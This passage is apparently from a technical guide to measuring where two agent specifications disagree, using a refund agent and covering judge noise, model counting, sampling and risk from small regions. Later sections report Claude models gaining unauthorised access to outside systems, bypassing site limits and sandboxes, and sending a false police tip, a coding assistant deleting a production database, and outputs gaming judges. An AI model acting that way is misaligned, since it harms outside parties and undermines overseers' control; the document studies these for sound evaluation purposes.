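It is therefore better to measure r directly by giving the judge the same specification twice. The consistency of verdicts across repeated runs varies by judge and task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and reversed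 its verdict 6.4% of the time on average.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time on one benchmark, but changed its verdict on 18.9% of items when the two answers swapped places.

Repeated runs with the same specification text also miss errors caused by its wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small models judge the same agent runs under a safety policy and under rewrites that three annotators confirmed had the same meaning. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeated runs did. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. Small judges like these can detect a large real difference, but a measured difference of 5% between two policies might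 come entirely from phrasing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than repeated runs did. The most useful noise floor for specification A is the rate at which verdicts differ between A and a rewrite with the same meaning.

If people can check some of the results, a more general correction is available. Let s be the proportion of real disagreements that the judge reports, and t the proportion of real agreements that it reports as agreements. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally a method for medical tests, is

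d = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This formula reduces to the earlier one when s and t both equal 1 − r. If s is 90% and t is 97%, an observed rate of 7.8% becomes 5.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and t. When disagreements are rare, t matters most. Even if people check 1,000 real agreements, the uncertainty in t alone gives d a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points in this example.

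The values of s and t may not carry over to another pair of specifications. Similarly, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when judges graded two models' answers, reusing one model's calibration for the other could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. The correction also fails if the judge reports no disagreements, because reweighting zero reports cannot recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of agent conversations in which the judge flagged nothing.

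### Published model specifications

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and researchers have tested these documents with large sets of generated scenarios. In the largest such study covered here, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. Language models then wrote requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair, along with versions that lean towards one of them, which produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

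Twelve models then answered the scenarios, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios. This rate of roughly a quarter is neither a uniform share nor a deployment share, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke conflict and compared models' behaviour rather than the verdicts of two specifications.

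The study also tested how clearly OpenAI's Model Spec separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 5,000 responses against it. Claude flagged 48% as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. The researchers checked examples and attributed most of the conflicts to different readings of the text rather than oversights.

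These figures imply that if one model applies specification A and another applies B, two identical specifications would appear to differ on 23% to 32% of such responses from disagreement between the models alone. Using the same model for both removes that disagreement, but the result then depends on how that model interprets an ambiguous text.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures this ambiguity directly. A language model receives two policies and tries to write cases that one permits and the other forbids. Simulated readers with different backgrounds then judge every policy on these cases. If a proportion x of the readers' verdicts on a case is "permitted", the disagreement score is 4x(1 − x), and the policy's score is the average over all cases. Half of this score is the chance that two independent readers disagree, which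 is the noise floor for that policy and set of cases.

The simulated scores correlated substantially with those of human readers in one policy area. Dong and colleagues treat the scores as relative because they depend on the chosen cases and readers. Cases written to divide two policies are good for finding disagreements, but how often they appear in the test set depends on the instructions given to the model that wrote them. Importance weights cannot correct this if nobody knows how likely the model was to write each case.

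Generated cases can still help estimate a deployment share if a tester uses them to define strata. The tester can group the cases by kind of conflict, find how common each kind is in the request log, and judge a random sample of real requests of each kind. If requests in which a customer's privacy conflicts with a fraud check make up 0.5% of the log, and the two specifications differ on 30% of those sampled, that stratum adds 0.15 percentage points to the estimated share. Requests that match none of the generated kinds need their own stratum.

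## Checking the figure and looking inside the region

Several programs contribute to a count of disagreements. One writes the rules as formulas, another turns numbers into bits, a third simplifies the result, and a counter does the rest. An error in any of them can produce a plausible number. Four checks catch different kinds of error, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Count a shrunken version of the input space by brute force.
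2. Confirm that the separate counts add up to the number of valid inputs.
3. Run a second counter of a different kind.
4. Test a sample of counted inputs on the code that enforces the rules.

A typical encoding mistake is to use the wrong "less than" comparison. Bit-vector solvers have two, one for numbers that can be negative and one for numbers that cannot. If the refund amount is compared as a number that can be negative, its top bit acts as a minus sign, so $1,023 becomes −$1 and passes every upper limit. The same happens to order ages above 127 days. The refund agent's disagreement region would then measure 290,875 inputs instead of 90,043.

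### Brute force on a small copy

Suppose amounts run only from 0 to 15 and ages from 0 to 7. The limits of $20, $500 and 90 days become 2, 6 and 2, which keeps the amount limits in order and leaves values on both sides of each limit. This smaller version has 512 inputs. Ordinary code that applies the two rules to each input finds 38 A-only and 33 B-only inputs. With the wrong comparison, the counting tools would give 22 and 165, which clearly don't match. Checking a smaller version cannot catch errors that appear only at full size, such as rounding in very large counts.

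Tiny cases are also good at exposing bugs in the counters. *TestMC* (Usman, Wang and Khurshid, 2020) tested four counters on 6.65 million formulas with at most four variables and four clauses, and on 10 million random formulas that were mostly larger. One of the counters, Ganak, gave a wrong count for almost four million of the tiny formulas and for none of the random ones. The option meant to turn on projected counting turned it off instead, which didn't affect the random formulas because none of them required a projected count. Ganak's developers have since fixed the bug.

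Another counter, dSharp, returned a count of 1 for the contradiction "x and not x". When two specifications are equivalent, both difference formulas are contradictions, so a bug like this would make the specifications appear to disagree. Using an ordinary solver to search each difference formula for a witness first avoids the problem, because a formula without a witness has a count of zero.

### Adding up

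Every valid input is in exactly one of four sets. For the refund agent, the sum is

82,756 (A-only) + 7,287 (B-only) + 307,644 (both permit) + 650,889 (both forbid) = 1,048,576

The check works only if the counter computes all four numbers separately. If someone gets the last one by subtraction, the sum will be right even if the other three are wrong. The number of inputs that only A permits plus the number that both permit should also equal a separate count of everything A permits, which is 390,400. Specification A doesn't include the order's age, so a tool that counts assignments to only the variables in the formula would return 1,525, which is too small by a factor of 256.

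Usman and colleagues used a similar test, which splits a formula on one variable and adds the two counts. It exposed 49% of Ganak's wrong counts and 25% of dSharp's errors on contradictions, so checking that counts add up misses many errors. Such a check would also miss the wrong comparison, because the four counts would all come from the same faulty formulas and still add up to 1,048,576.

### A second counter

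A second counter helps most if it works differently from the first. Ganak and dSharp both build on an older counter, sharpSAT, so both could have inherited the same bug from it. It is better to check either one against a hashing-based counter, such as ApproxMC, or a decision diagram.

Shaw and Meel compared csb's exact counts with estimates from an older approximate tool, and the two were within a factor of 1.8 on every formula that both tools could count. This agreement is evidence only against large errors. If someone encoded A's limit as "below 500", the exact count would be 89,787 instead of 90,043, and an estimate of 83,968 would be consistent with either. Comparing two exact counters on the same formula would not reveal this mistake either.

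### The real enforcement code

For the remaining check, a tester draws inputs from each of the four sets, runs both specifications' real code on them without paying anything, and compares the verdicts with the set each input came from. With the wrong comparison, 97% of the supposed B-only inputs would not be B-only, so one or two draws from that set would probably reveal the error. If 300 independent, uniform draws from a set produce no mismatch, the tester can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the set is misclassified.

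Small encoding errors need deliberate tests because random draws can miss them. Wrongly encoding the limit in A as "below 500" would hide 256 disagreements among 958,789 supposed agreements, and it would take about 11,200 random draws from these to have a 95% chance of hitting one. Testing the amounts 20, 21, 499, 500 and 501 with ages of 90 and 91 days and every combination of the yes/no fields takes only 40 tests and finds the error.

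### Probabilistic exact and certified counts

Ganak and its successor Ganak2 are "probabilistic exact" counters. The user sets a failure probability δ, and the count is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike an approximate counter's (ε, δ) guarantee, this one has no tolerance ε. If the count is wrong, nothing limits the size of the error.

The risk comes from the short codes in the cache. If the codes are 64 bits long and the cache has held 100 million subproblems, the chance that at least two of them share a code is about 1 in 3,700. Running the counter again with a different random seed makes an undetected error of this kind very unlikely, but it doesn't protect against ordinary bugs.

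Certified counting deals with those. The counter, or a program working with it, also writes a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes the certificate format CPOG. A CPOG certificate contains a circuit of the kind that compilation produces and a proof that the circuit has the same solutions as the formula. The checker confirms the proof and the circuit's structure, then computes the count from the circuit.

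The checker has to be right too. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) found that an unverified CPOG checker gave wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because of an error in one line of code. Their own tool turns a certificate into a theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It succeeded on 96 of 180 competition formulas. For these, producing the certificate typically took 30 seconds and checking it took another 16. Nearly all the failures happened before the check, in counting or in producing the certificate.

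Approximate counts are harder to certify because a correct run can still give a poor estimate by chance. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that ApproxMC's method has its (ε, δ) guarantee. It is then enough to check that each run followed the method.

For the example run on the refund agent, which ended with 41 disagreements after 11 parity constraints, one round's certificate would contain the number 11 and two lists:

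- at least 73 disagreements that satisfy the first ten constraints, which shows that ten were too few;
- the 41 disagreements that satisfy all 11.

The certificate does not prove that the second list is complete. To confirm that it is, the checker excludes the 41 disagreements from the formula and calls a separate set of tools. One of them, a SAT solver, has to prove that no other disagreement satisfies all 11 constraints, and another, a verified program, checks the proof. The check does not depend on how the counter found the number 11. At δ = 0.2 there are nine rounds, so these tools have to produce and check nine such proofs.

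ApproxMC solved 1,211 of 1,896 test formulas, and the version that writes certificates solved 1,202. The checker confirmed 1,018 of those (84.7%) within the same time and memory limits, and on average took 4.6 times as long as the counter. The work also uncovered a bug in the underlying SAT solver that random testing had missed, a slight bias in ApproxMC's random bits, and a missing condition in the published proof.

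The certificate still relies on a trusted source of random bits, and it doesn't cover preprocessing or the newer rounding method. An uncertified ApproxMC that used both solved 1,787 of the formulas, so fewer formulas can be solved with certification. This certification method is the only one for approximate counts that Fichte and Szeider mention in their October 2026 overview of related work.

All these certificates cover only the formula. A certificate for the refund formulas with the wrong comparison would confirm their count of 290,875. Fichte and Szeider require the user to prove separately that the formula's solutions match the objects of interest, and Shaw and Meel leave such a proof for csb's translation into true/false variables to future work. For most comparisons, testing the enforcement code is therefore a better use of time than certification. A certificate makes sense when the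 formula is well tested, the count is too large for brute force, and an important decision depends on it.

### Drawing inputs from the region

Anyone deciding whether the disagreements matter will want to read some of them. The first witnesses from a solver are a poor selection because many solvers try "false" first for each variable. For the refund agent, the first witness is then a $0 refund to an unverified customer, without approval, on an order placed today, which B permits and A forbids. If the solver then excludes each witness and changes the last bits first, its first 91 witnesses are all $0 refunds that differ only in the age of the order. Starting the solver from random seeds adds variety, but *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) warns that this gives weak guarantees of uniformity or none.

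An almost-uniform sampler gives a guarantee. If the region has N inputs, each one comes up with a probability between 1/((1 + ε)N) and (1 + ε)/N. The sampler UniGen, from *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014), works much like a hashing-based counter:

1. List the solutions. If there are only a few, return one at random.
2. Otherwise, estimate their number and work out roughly how many parity constraints would leave a small cell.
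3. Add that many random constraints and list the solutions in the cell.
4. If the cell has a suitable size, return one of its solutions at random. If not, try again with one more constraint, up to a limit, and then return nothing.

UniGen requires ε to be above 1.71, so its guarantee allows an input to come up about 2.7 times too often or too rarely. That is fine for picking examples to read, but too loose for estimating what share of the region each kind of disagreement makes up. A counter can estimate those shares better.

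A uniform-like sampler has no guarantee. CMSGen, the best-known one, randomises many of a SAT solver's choices, and its developers tuned it with statistical tests of uniformity. Shaw and Meel report that such tests could not distinguish its output from an almost-uniform sampler's on a large set of formulas. They built both samplers into csb and asked each for 500 samples from 661 formulas:

| Sampler | Guarantee | Formulas sampled | Average time | Median time |
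|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen | almost uniform | 641 | 283.7 s | 78.4 s |
| CMSGen | none | 660 | 6.6 s | 1.17 s |

The guarantee makes sampling about 43 times slower on average. CMSGen is good enough for finding examples to discuss, but a bound such as "less than 1% misclassified" requires samples from a known distribution.

An exact count makes truly uniform sampling possible. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) describes Smarch, a sampler that picks a random whole number below the number of solutions and uses further counts to turn it into values for the variables. For the refund agent, a sampler could pick a random number from 1 to 90,043. Numbers up to 82,756 would give an A-only input, and the rest would give a B-only input. More counts would then determine the remaining fields.

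Even a perfect uniform sampler can miss important kinds of disagreement. Of 100 uniform draws from the refund agent's region, about 92 would be A-only, nearly all of them for old orders. The chance of seeing even one unapproved $500 refund on a recent order is about one in ten, although this class makes up 30% of the deployment share. Drawing a few inputs from each kind of disagreement is better.

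### Which clause causes the disagreement

The kinds of disagreement can be identified from the clauses of the rules. Two clauses of B can make a refund A-only: the 90-day limit and the requirement that the amount be below $500. Adding each clause's condition to the A-only formula and counting again gives the number of inputs that each clause alone forbids and the number that both forbid.

All B-only refunds come from a single difference, B's exception for small refunds to unverified customers. They split usefully by whether a supervisor has approved them:

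| Kind of disagreement | Inputs | Share of the region | Deployment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-only: 90-day limit alone | 82,500 | 91.6% | 2.31% |
| A-only: exactly $500 alone | 91 | 0.1% | 1.66% |
| A-only: both | 165 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| B-only: supervisor approved | 5,376 | 6.0% | 0.15% |
| B-only: no approval | 1,911 | 2.1% | 1.31% |

The 165 inputs that both clauses forbid need their own row so that they are counted only once. If each clause's row included everything that clause forbids, the counts would be 82,665 for the 90-day limit and 256 for the $500 boundary, and their sum would be 165 too high.

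The 90-day limit alone accounts for 99.7% of the A-only inputs, and it may well be the reason the shop wrote B. If so, most of the region is the intended change, and its size is no cause for concern. Adding the 90-day limit for unapproved refunds to A leaves 7,378 disagreements with B, namely the 91 at exactly $500 and all 7,287 on the B-only side. These are 8% of the original region but 57% of its deployment share, and somebody should ask whether the shop intended them.

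Deleting a clause and measuring how much the count falls is less reliable. Without the 90-day limit, B would also allow small unapproved refunds to unverified customers on old orders, which A forbids. The A-only count would fall by 82,500, but the B-only count would rise by 3,465, so the region would shrink by only 79,035.

### What a report should contain

A bare statement such as "the specifications differ on 8.6% of inputs" leaves out the choices that produced the number. Fichte and Hecher describe a useful minimum for the counting step. In their competitions, each counter has to state whether its result is exact, approximate or heuristic, how precise its arithmetic is, and which type of count it computed. A comparison of two specifications needs more. For the refund agent, a report might look like this:

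| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specifications | A (in use) and B (proposed), with version numbers |
| Input space | amount in whole dollars, 0–1,023; order age, 0–255 days; customer verified or not; supervisor approved or not |
| Validity constraint | amount and age within these ranges; 1,048,576 valid inputs |
| Counts | A-only 82,756; B-only 7,287; both permit 307,644; both forbid 650,889 |
| Uniform share | A-only 7.89%; B-only 0.69% |
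| Deployment share | A-only 4.02% (2.36% to 10.94%); B-only 1.46% (1.34% to 4.38%) |
| Distribution | estimated frequency of each field, with fields treated as independent; ranges cover four alternative forecasts |
| Method and guarantee | exact; a program tried every input |
| Checks | counts add up; a separate count by classes agrees; 40 boundary inputs match the enforcement code |
| Main causes | 90-day limit (82,500 inputs, intended); $500 boundary (91, unexplained); both (165); small refunds to unverified customers (7,287, unexplained) |

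The report should also list at least one witness for each cause, with both verdicts:

| Customer | Supervisor | Amount | Order age | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verified | not approved | $300 | 120 days | permits | forbids |
| verified | not approved | $500 | 30 days | permits | forbids |
| verified | not approved | $500 | 120 days | permits | forbids |
| unverified | approved | $15 | 120 days | forbids | permits |
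| unverified | not approved | $15 | 7 days | forbids | permits |

If the counts came from ApproxMC, the method entry would instead give the tolerance, the confidence, the random seed and the version of the tool. The tolerance and confidence could be written as "each one-sided count within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with probability at least 90%". The counts would also need rounding, because an estimate of 83,968 looks more precise than it is.

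## When a very small region still matters

The 91 inputs at exactly $500 make up 0.0087% of the refund agent's input space, and a test of 1,000 random inputs would miss all of them 92% of the time. Ignoring a region this small is sometimes right, depending on how many requests the system handles, how serious a wrong verdict would be, who chooses the inputs and how much conditions may change.

Whether a small region matters also depends on which specification is running. Usually one runs and the other describes what the owner wants. If the running specification permits too much, the agent can do something the owner didn't want. If it forbids too much, a customer goes without a refund, for example, or a supervisor gets extra work. The first kind of mistake is often harder to undo, so a small region where the running specification permits too much deserves more attention than an equally small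 one where it forbids too much.

### Many requests

A system that handles n requests a day with a deployment share of s averages n × s disagreements a day. With a share of one in a million and ten million requests a day, it averages ten. If requests are independent, the chance of a day without any disagreements is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. A system with the same share but only 1,000 requests a day would run for almost three years on average before its first disagreement, though it has a 31% chance of one within a year.

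Tests before launch rarely cover as many requests as the system will receive in use. If 10,000 test requests produce no disagreement, the rule of three puts the share of requests on which the specifications disagree below 0.03%. At ten million requests a day, this still allows up to 3,000 disagreements daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million test requests with no disagreement.

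The calculation needs the deployment share. Under the uniform share, a shop with 1,000 requests a day would expect one of the 91 inputs at $500 every 11 or 12 days. Under the deployment share, it would expect 17 of them a day, because customers like round amounts.

A modest sample can easily miss a serious event. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs of AI agents. In six runs, from three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of containing none of the six. The rate of one in 23,500 doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the models' task in these evaluations was to attack computer systems.

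Ten wrong verdicts in ten million still matter if one of them can empty an account. If all ten are ordinary mistakes, such as a $15 refund that should have waited for an identity check, an operator could fairly call the record excellent and point out that human clerks make far more mistakes.

### Unequal harm

Let h(x) be the harm from a wrong verdict on input x, in dollars or some other unit. The expected loss per request is

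sum over x in D of p(x) × h(x)

A single percentage leaves out h, the loss per request in the region, so it cannot rank two disagreement regions by importance. A region that covers 10% of requests and costs $10 each time has an expected loss of $1 per request. So does a region that covers one request in a million and costs $1 million each time, although its share of requests is 100,000 times smaller.

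The expected loss also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. With 1,000 requests a day, both regions cost $365,000 a year on average. The common one costs close to that amount every year, but the rare one costs nothing in 69% of years and at least $1 million in the rest, which could bankrupt a small company. One measure of this tail risk is the average loss over the worst 1% of requests, which is $10 for the common region and $100 for the rare one.

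*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of AI agents by multiplying the probability of violations by their severity. A violation counts 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks. The paper keeps this score out of its overall reliability average, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes, and treats any decline in the score as breaking a hard constraint.

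Their scale has a maximum of 1, which matters for very small regions. One incident they cite is a coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. On their scale, the deletion can count for at most four times as much as a minor slip. If harm were measured in money, the ratio could easily be a million.

A rough guess at the harm h is often enough to show that a rare region matters, although multiplying by a guess makes the product look more exact than it is, and h is usually a guess. If the $1 million in the example could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the rare region costs between $0.10 and $10 per request on average, so its small share is not a reason to dismiss it. The objection to multiplying by harm is stronger when harms lie in a narrow range. The refund agent can never pay out more than $1,023 at a time, so a region with a deployment share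 of one in a million costs at most about a tenth of a cent per request.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

Both calculations use a forecast of which inputs will occur. An attacker who looks for the disagreement region makes that forecast worthless.

Two of the real security patches that Sarker and colleagues measured have tiny disagreement regions. One Linux patch changes the program's behaviour only for values from 8 to 63, which are 56 of the 2^32 possible inputs. An FFmpeg patch changes it for only one input, a count of zero. Uniform random testing would need about 230 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting the first region and 13 billion for the second. Yet both patches fixed flaws serious enough for an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. An attacker has no reason to draw at random, because the patches are public and comparing the old code with the new reveals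 the affected values. Zero is also among the first values any tester tries.

Sarker and colleagues instead recommend giving more attention to the patch that affects 87.5% of inputs than to these two. They argue that a larger change can break more, and that attacks are more likely to succeed when many inputs trigger a flaw. The first argument is a good reason to test that patch more thoroughly. The second holds for an attacker who guesses blindly, but not for one who can read the code or learn from refusals.

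The refund agent shows the difference. Suppose A is running and B is what the shop wants. The chance that 10,000 uniform tries include at least one of the 91 inputs at $500 is

1 − (1 − 91/2^20)^10,000 = 58%

Somebody who can see A's verdicts needs far fewer tests. For a verified customer with a recent order and no supervisor, they could test the amount in the middle of the range, keep the upper half if A permits it and the lower half if not, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find the largest amount that A permits, which is $500. The search ends in the disagreement region because the most profitable permitted request is at A's limit, where A and B differ. Choosing requests to maximise the refund therefore raises the share that fall in the disagreement region from 0.0087% to 100%.

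How much a small region matters depends on what the searcher gains from it. On a recent order, B would permit $499 without a supervisor, so the searcher gains only one dollar. On an order more than 90 days old, B permits nothing without a supervisor, so the searcher gains the full $500. A searcher has reason to look for a small region only if it contains something better than the inputs on which both specifications agree.

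### Optimisation without an attacker

Training an AI model or choosing the best of many outputs is also a search, even if nobody intends an attack, because it favours whatever an imperfect rule rates too highly. Most research on this problem concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers, but the same mechanism applies to rules that permit or forbid.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the simplest case, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its top score to a kind of bad answer that makes up 3/N of the language model's normal output. The chance that at least one of N answers is of this kind is

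1 − (1 − 3/N)^N > 1 − e^−3 = 95%

With N = 1,000, an error that affects 0.3% of ordinary answers can therefore determine 95% of the answers that users get.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method of selection. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the answers the language model normally gives. Let C measure how unusual the desired answers are: if the language model gives the ideal answer once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000. There are then cases in which any method falls short of the ideal by at least

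¼ × √(C × ε²)

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the error ε² is 0.0001, which most evaluators would call excellent, the shortfall in quality can still be 0.25. A low error under the original distribution therefore does not ensure a good result after optimisation. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds that ordinary success measures can hide this problem. When N is 99, the best of N answers beats a fresh answer 99% of the time as scored by the reward model, but the possible shortfall in true quality keeps growing with the square root of N.

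The theorem covers the worst case, and in practice the effect is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, true performance rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger.

Some errors cannot do harm this way. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi also describes a harmful case, in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the model became no more precise at identifying defects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effects and identifies high scores for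 bad outputs as the classic cause of trouble. For constraint specifications, the counterpart is an input that the running rule wrongly permits. A wrongly forbidden input can't be exploited, although it may push an agent towards a worse alternative.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have and got around access restrictions. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that most of this was persistence, with the models working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

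A small region of disagreement matters more when an agent is persistent. If an agent tries 50 different ways to complete a blocked task, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling into a gap between the rule and its purpose, it has a 39% chance of finding at least one gap. Training can strengthen the habit of trying workarounds. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* mentions that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for working around the limits of their tools.

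### When the distribution changes

Even without any search, last year's requests may differ from next year's. A simple bound helps if the change is limited. Let p be the old distribution and q the new one. If no input becomes more than M times as likely, then q(x) ≤ M × p(x) for every x, and adding this up over the disagreement region gives

new share ≤ M × old share

A one-in-a-million share can then grow to at most M in a million. The bound depends on M only for inputs inside the region, where M may be easier to estimate than it is for all inputs.

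Another bound adds instead of multiplying. It belongs to the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a rule learned from one distribution works on another. Ben-David and colleagues measure the distance d between two distributions by looking at pairs of rules from a chosen class. For each pair, they ask how much the probability of a disagreement changes from p to q, and d is the largest such change. If the class contains A and B, it follows directly that

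new share ≤ old share + d

The distance d can never be more than the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The table uses that larger distance for three of the changes considered earlier, starting from a deployment share of 5.48%:

| Change | M | Bound from M | Distance | Bound from distance | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old orders rise from 3% to 12% | 4 | 21.9% | 9 points | 14.5% | 12.3% |
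| Small requests from unverified customers triple | 2.9 | 16.0% | 2.9 points | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Requests for $500 become requests for $499 | 17 | 93% | 2 points | 7.5% | 3.8% |

Adding the distance gives the better bound in all three cases, but for very small regions M gives the better one. If the old share is one in a million, using M for the last change gives a bound of 17 in a million, while adding the distance gives just over 2%.

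Ben-David and colleagues' full bound is for a learned rule and contains a third term, λ, which is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any one rule in the class achieves. This term drops out when A and B are both written down, but not if one of them stands for human judgement that no rule in the class captures well. The bound is vacuous once its terms add up to 1 or more, since no share can exceed 1. This happens when the two distributions hardly overlap and the class contains rules that can tell them apart, or when λ is large.

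The bound from M fails if the old distribution gives some input zero probability, because M is then infinite. The log of refunds paid under A therefore sets no limit on how often B would pay unverified customers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) finds the same obstacle in training on an imperfect score. Its bound on the loss uses a coverage factor that has no upper limit when the trained model often gives answers that are rare in the labelled examples. Strong optimisation tends to produce such answers, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A bound based on old data is therefore more useful for a change like a holiday season than for a new kind of agent.

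### Long sessions

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one session. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being one where the specifications disagree, a session of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of containing at least one disagreement.

The consequences can grow faster than this. Suppose one specification lets the agent save a customer's message to its memory and the other does not. Every later step that reads the memory may then go differently. If a disagreement at step t can change that step and all the remaining ones, the expected number of changed steps in a session of T steps is at most

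s × (1 + 2 + … + T) = s × T(T + 1)/2

For s = 0.1% and T = 100, this is 5.05 steps, compared with 0.1 if each disagreement affected only its own step. Doubling the session length roughly quadruples it. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this form for imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions. After a first mistake, the system may reach situations the expert never entered, where its measured error rate no longer applies. Likewise, a share measured on sessions under A may be wrong for situations that arise only after B gives a different verdict.

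Many sessions recover, however. If B refuses a payment and a supervisor then approves it, the session continues almost as it would have under A, and the effect grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Running whole sessions in a simulator under each specification shows which kind of growth applies, but comparing verdicts on single logged steps does not.

### Nearness

A region can contain almost no inputs and still lie close to almost all of them. This follows from concentration of measure, a group of theorems about spaces with many dimensions.

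Take inputs of n independent true/false bits, each equally likely to be true or false, and a region with share μ. Let d(x) be the number of bits that must change to move input x into the region. Changing one bit alters d(x) by at most 1. For functions like this, the chance of being at least t below the average is at most e^(−2t²/n), and the same limit applies to being at least t above it. Inputs inside the region have d(x) = 0 and probability μ, so the average distance can be at most √((n/2) × ln(1/μ)). All but a fraction η of inputs are then within

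√((n/2) × ln(1/μ)) + √((n/2) × ln(1/η))

bit flips of the region. For 1,000 bits, a share of one in a million and η = 1%, this is 83 + 48 = 131 flips. Two random inputs differ in about 500 bits, so 99% of inputs are much closer to the region than to a typical other input. Making the region a thousand times smaller raises the limit only from 131 to 150.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) obtains results of this kind for all product spaces, where fields are independent but their values need not be equally likely. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) describes attacks on classifiers over such spaces that find the nearby inputs in polynomial time. These attacks change on the order of √n fields and raise the error rate from 1% to 99%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes how, as the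 number of dimensions grows, ever smaller changes are enough to push most correctly classified inputs into the error region.

Real inputs may behave differently. Their fields depend on one another, so a request with 131 random flips may be invalid. An attacker may not control the fields that matter, such as whether a customer has a verified identity. Flips also differ in meaning, since one bit of the refund amount is worth $1 and another $512. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) states that its attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for particular distributions such as images or voice. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured concentration on real datasets and concluded that it was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

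The theorem is also weak for short inputs. For the refund agent's 20-bit inputs and the group of 91 at $500, the formula gives 16 bit flips out of a possible 20. Counting fields is more informative here. Changing at most four fields moves any request into this group, and if the request comes from a verified customer with a recent order and no supervisor, only the amount has to change.

### When a small region is acceptable

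The safest reason to accept a region is that its inputs cannot reach the rule, for example because the shop's order system rejects refunds after 90 days. But someone has to test that barrier. In the incidents of July 2026, Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then got into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later search that found several errors in how staff had set up the company's isolated test environments. Models had exploited these errors but had not compromised any outside system.

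A region is also acceptable if neither verdict does harm. For example, 512 of the refund agent's 90,043 disagreements concern refunds of $0, where permitting the refund changes nothing. Open cases, in which the written requirement allows both verdicts, are also acceptable. Somebody should check the whole group, because one harmless witness doesn't show that the other cases are harmless.

A second safeguard can make a region tolerable if it fails independently of the rule. If the rule wrongly permits ten actions a day and the safeguard stops 99% of them, one gets through every ten days. If the safeguard shares a blind spot with the rule and misses 20% of these actions, two get through every day. In one case from Anthropic's October report, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website. The Tribune recounts that a filter marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it. The filter worked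 independently of the model's instructions, but one success is little evidence of how often it would work. Anthropic also tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one, though this is less reassuring about new cases.

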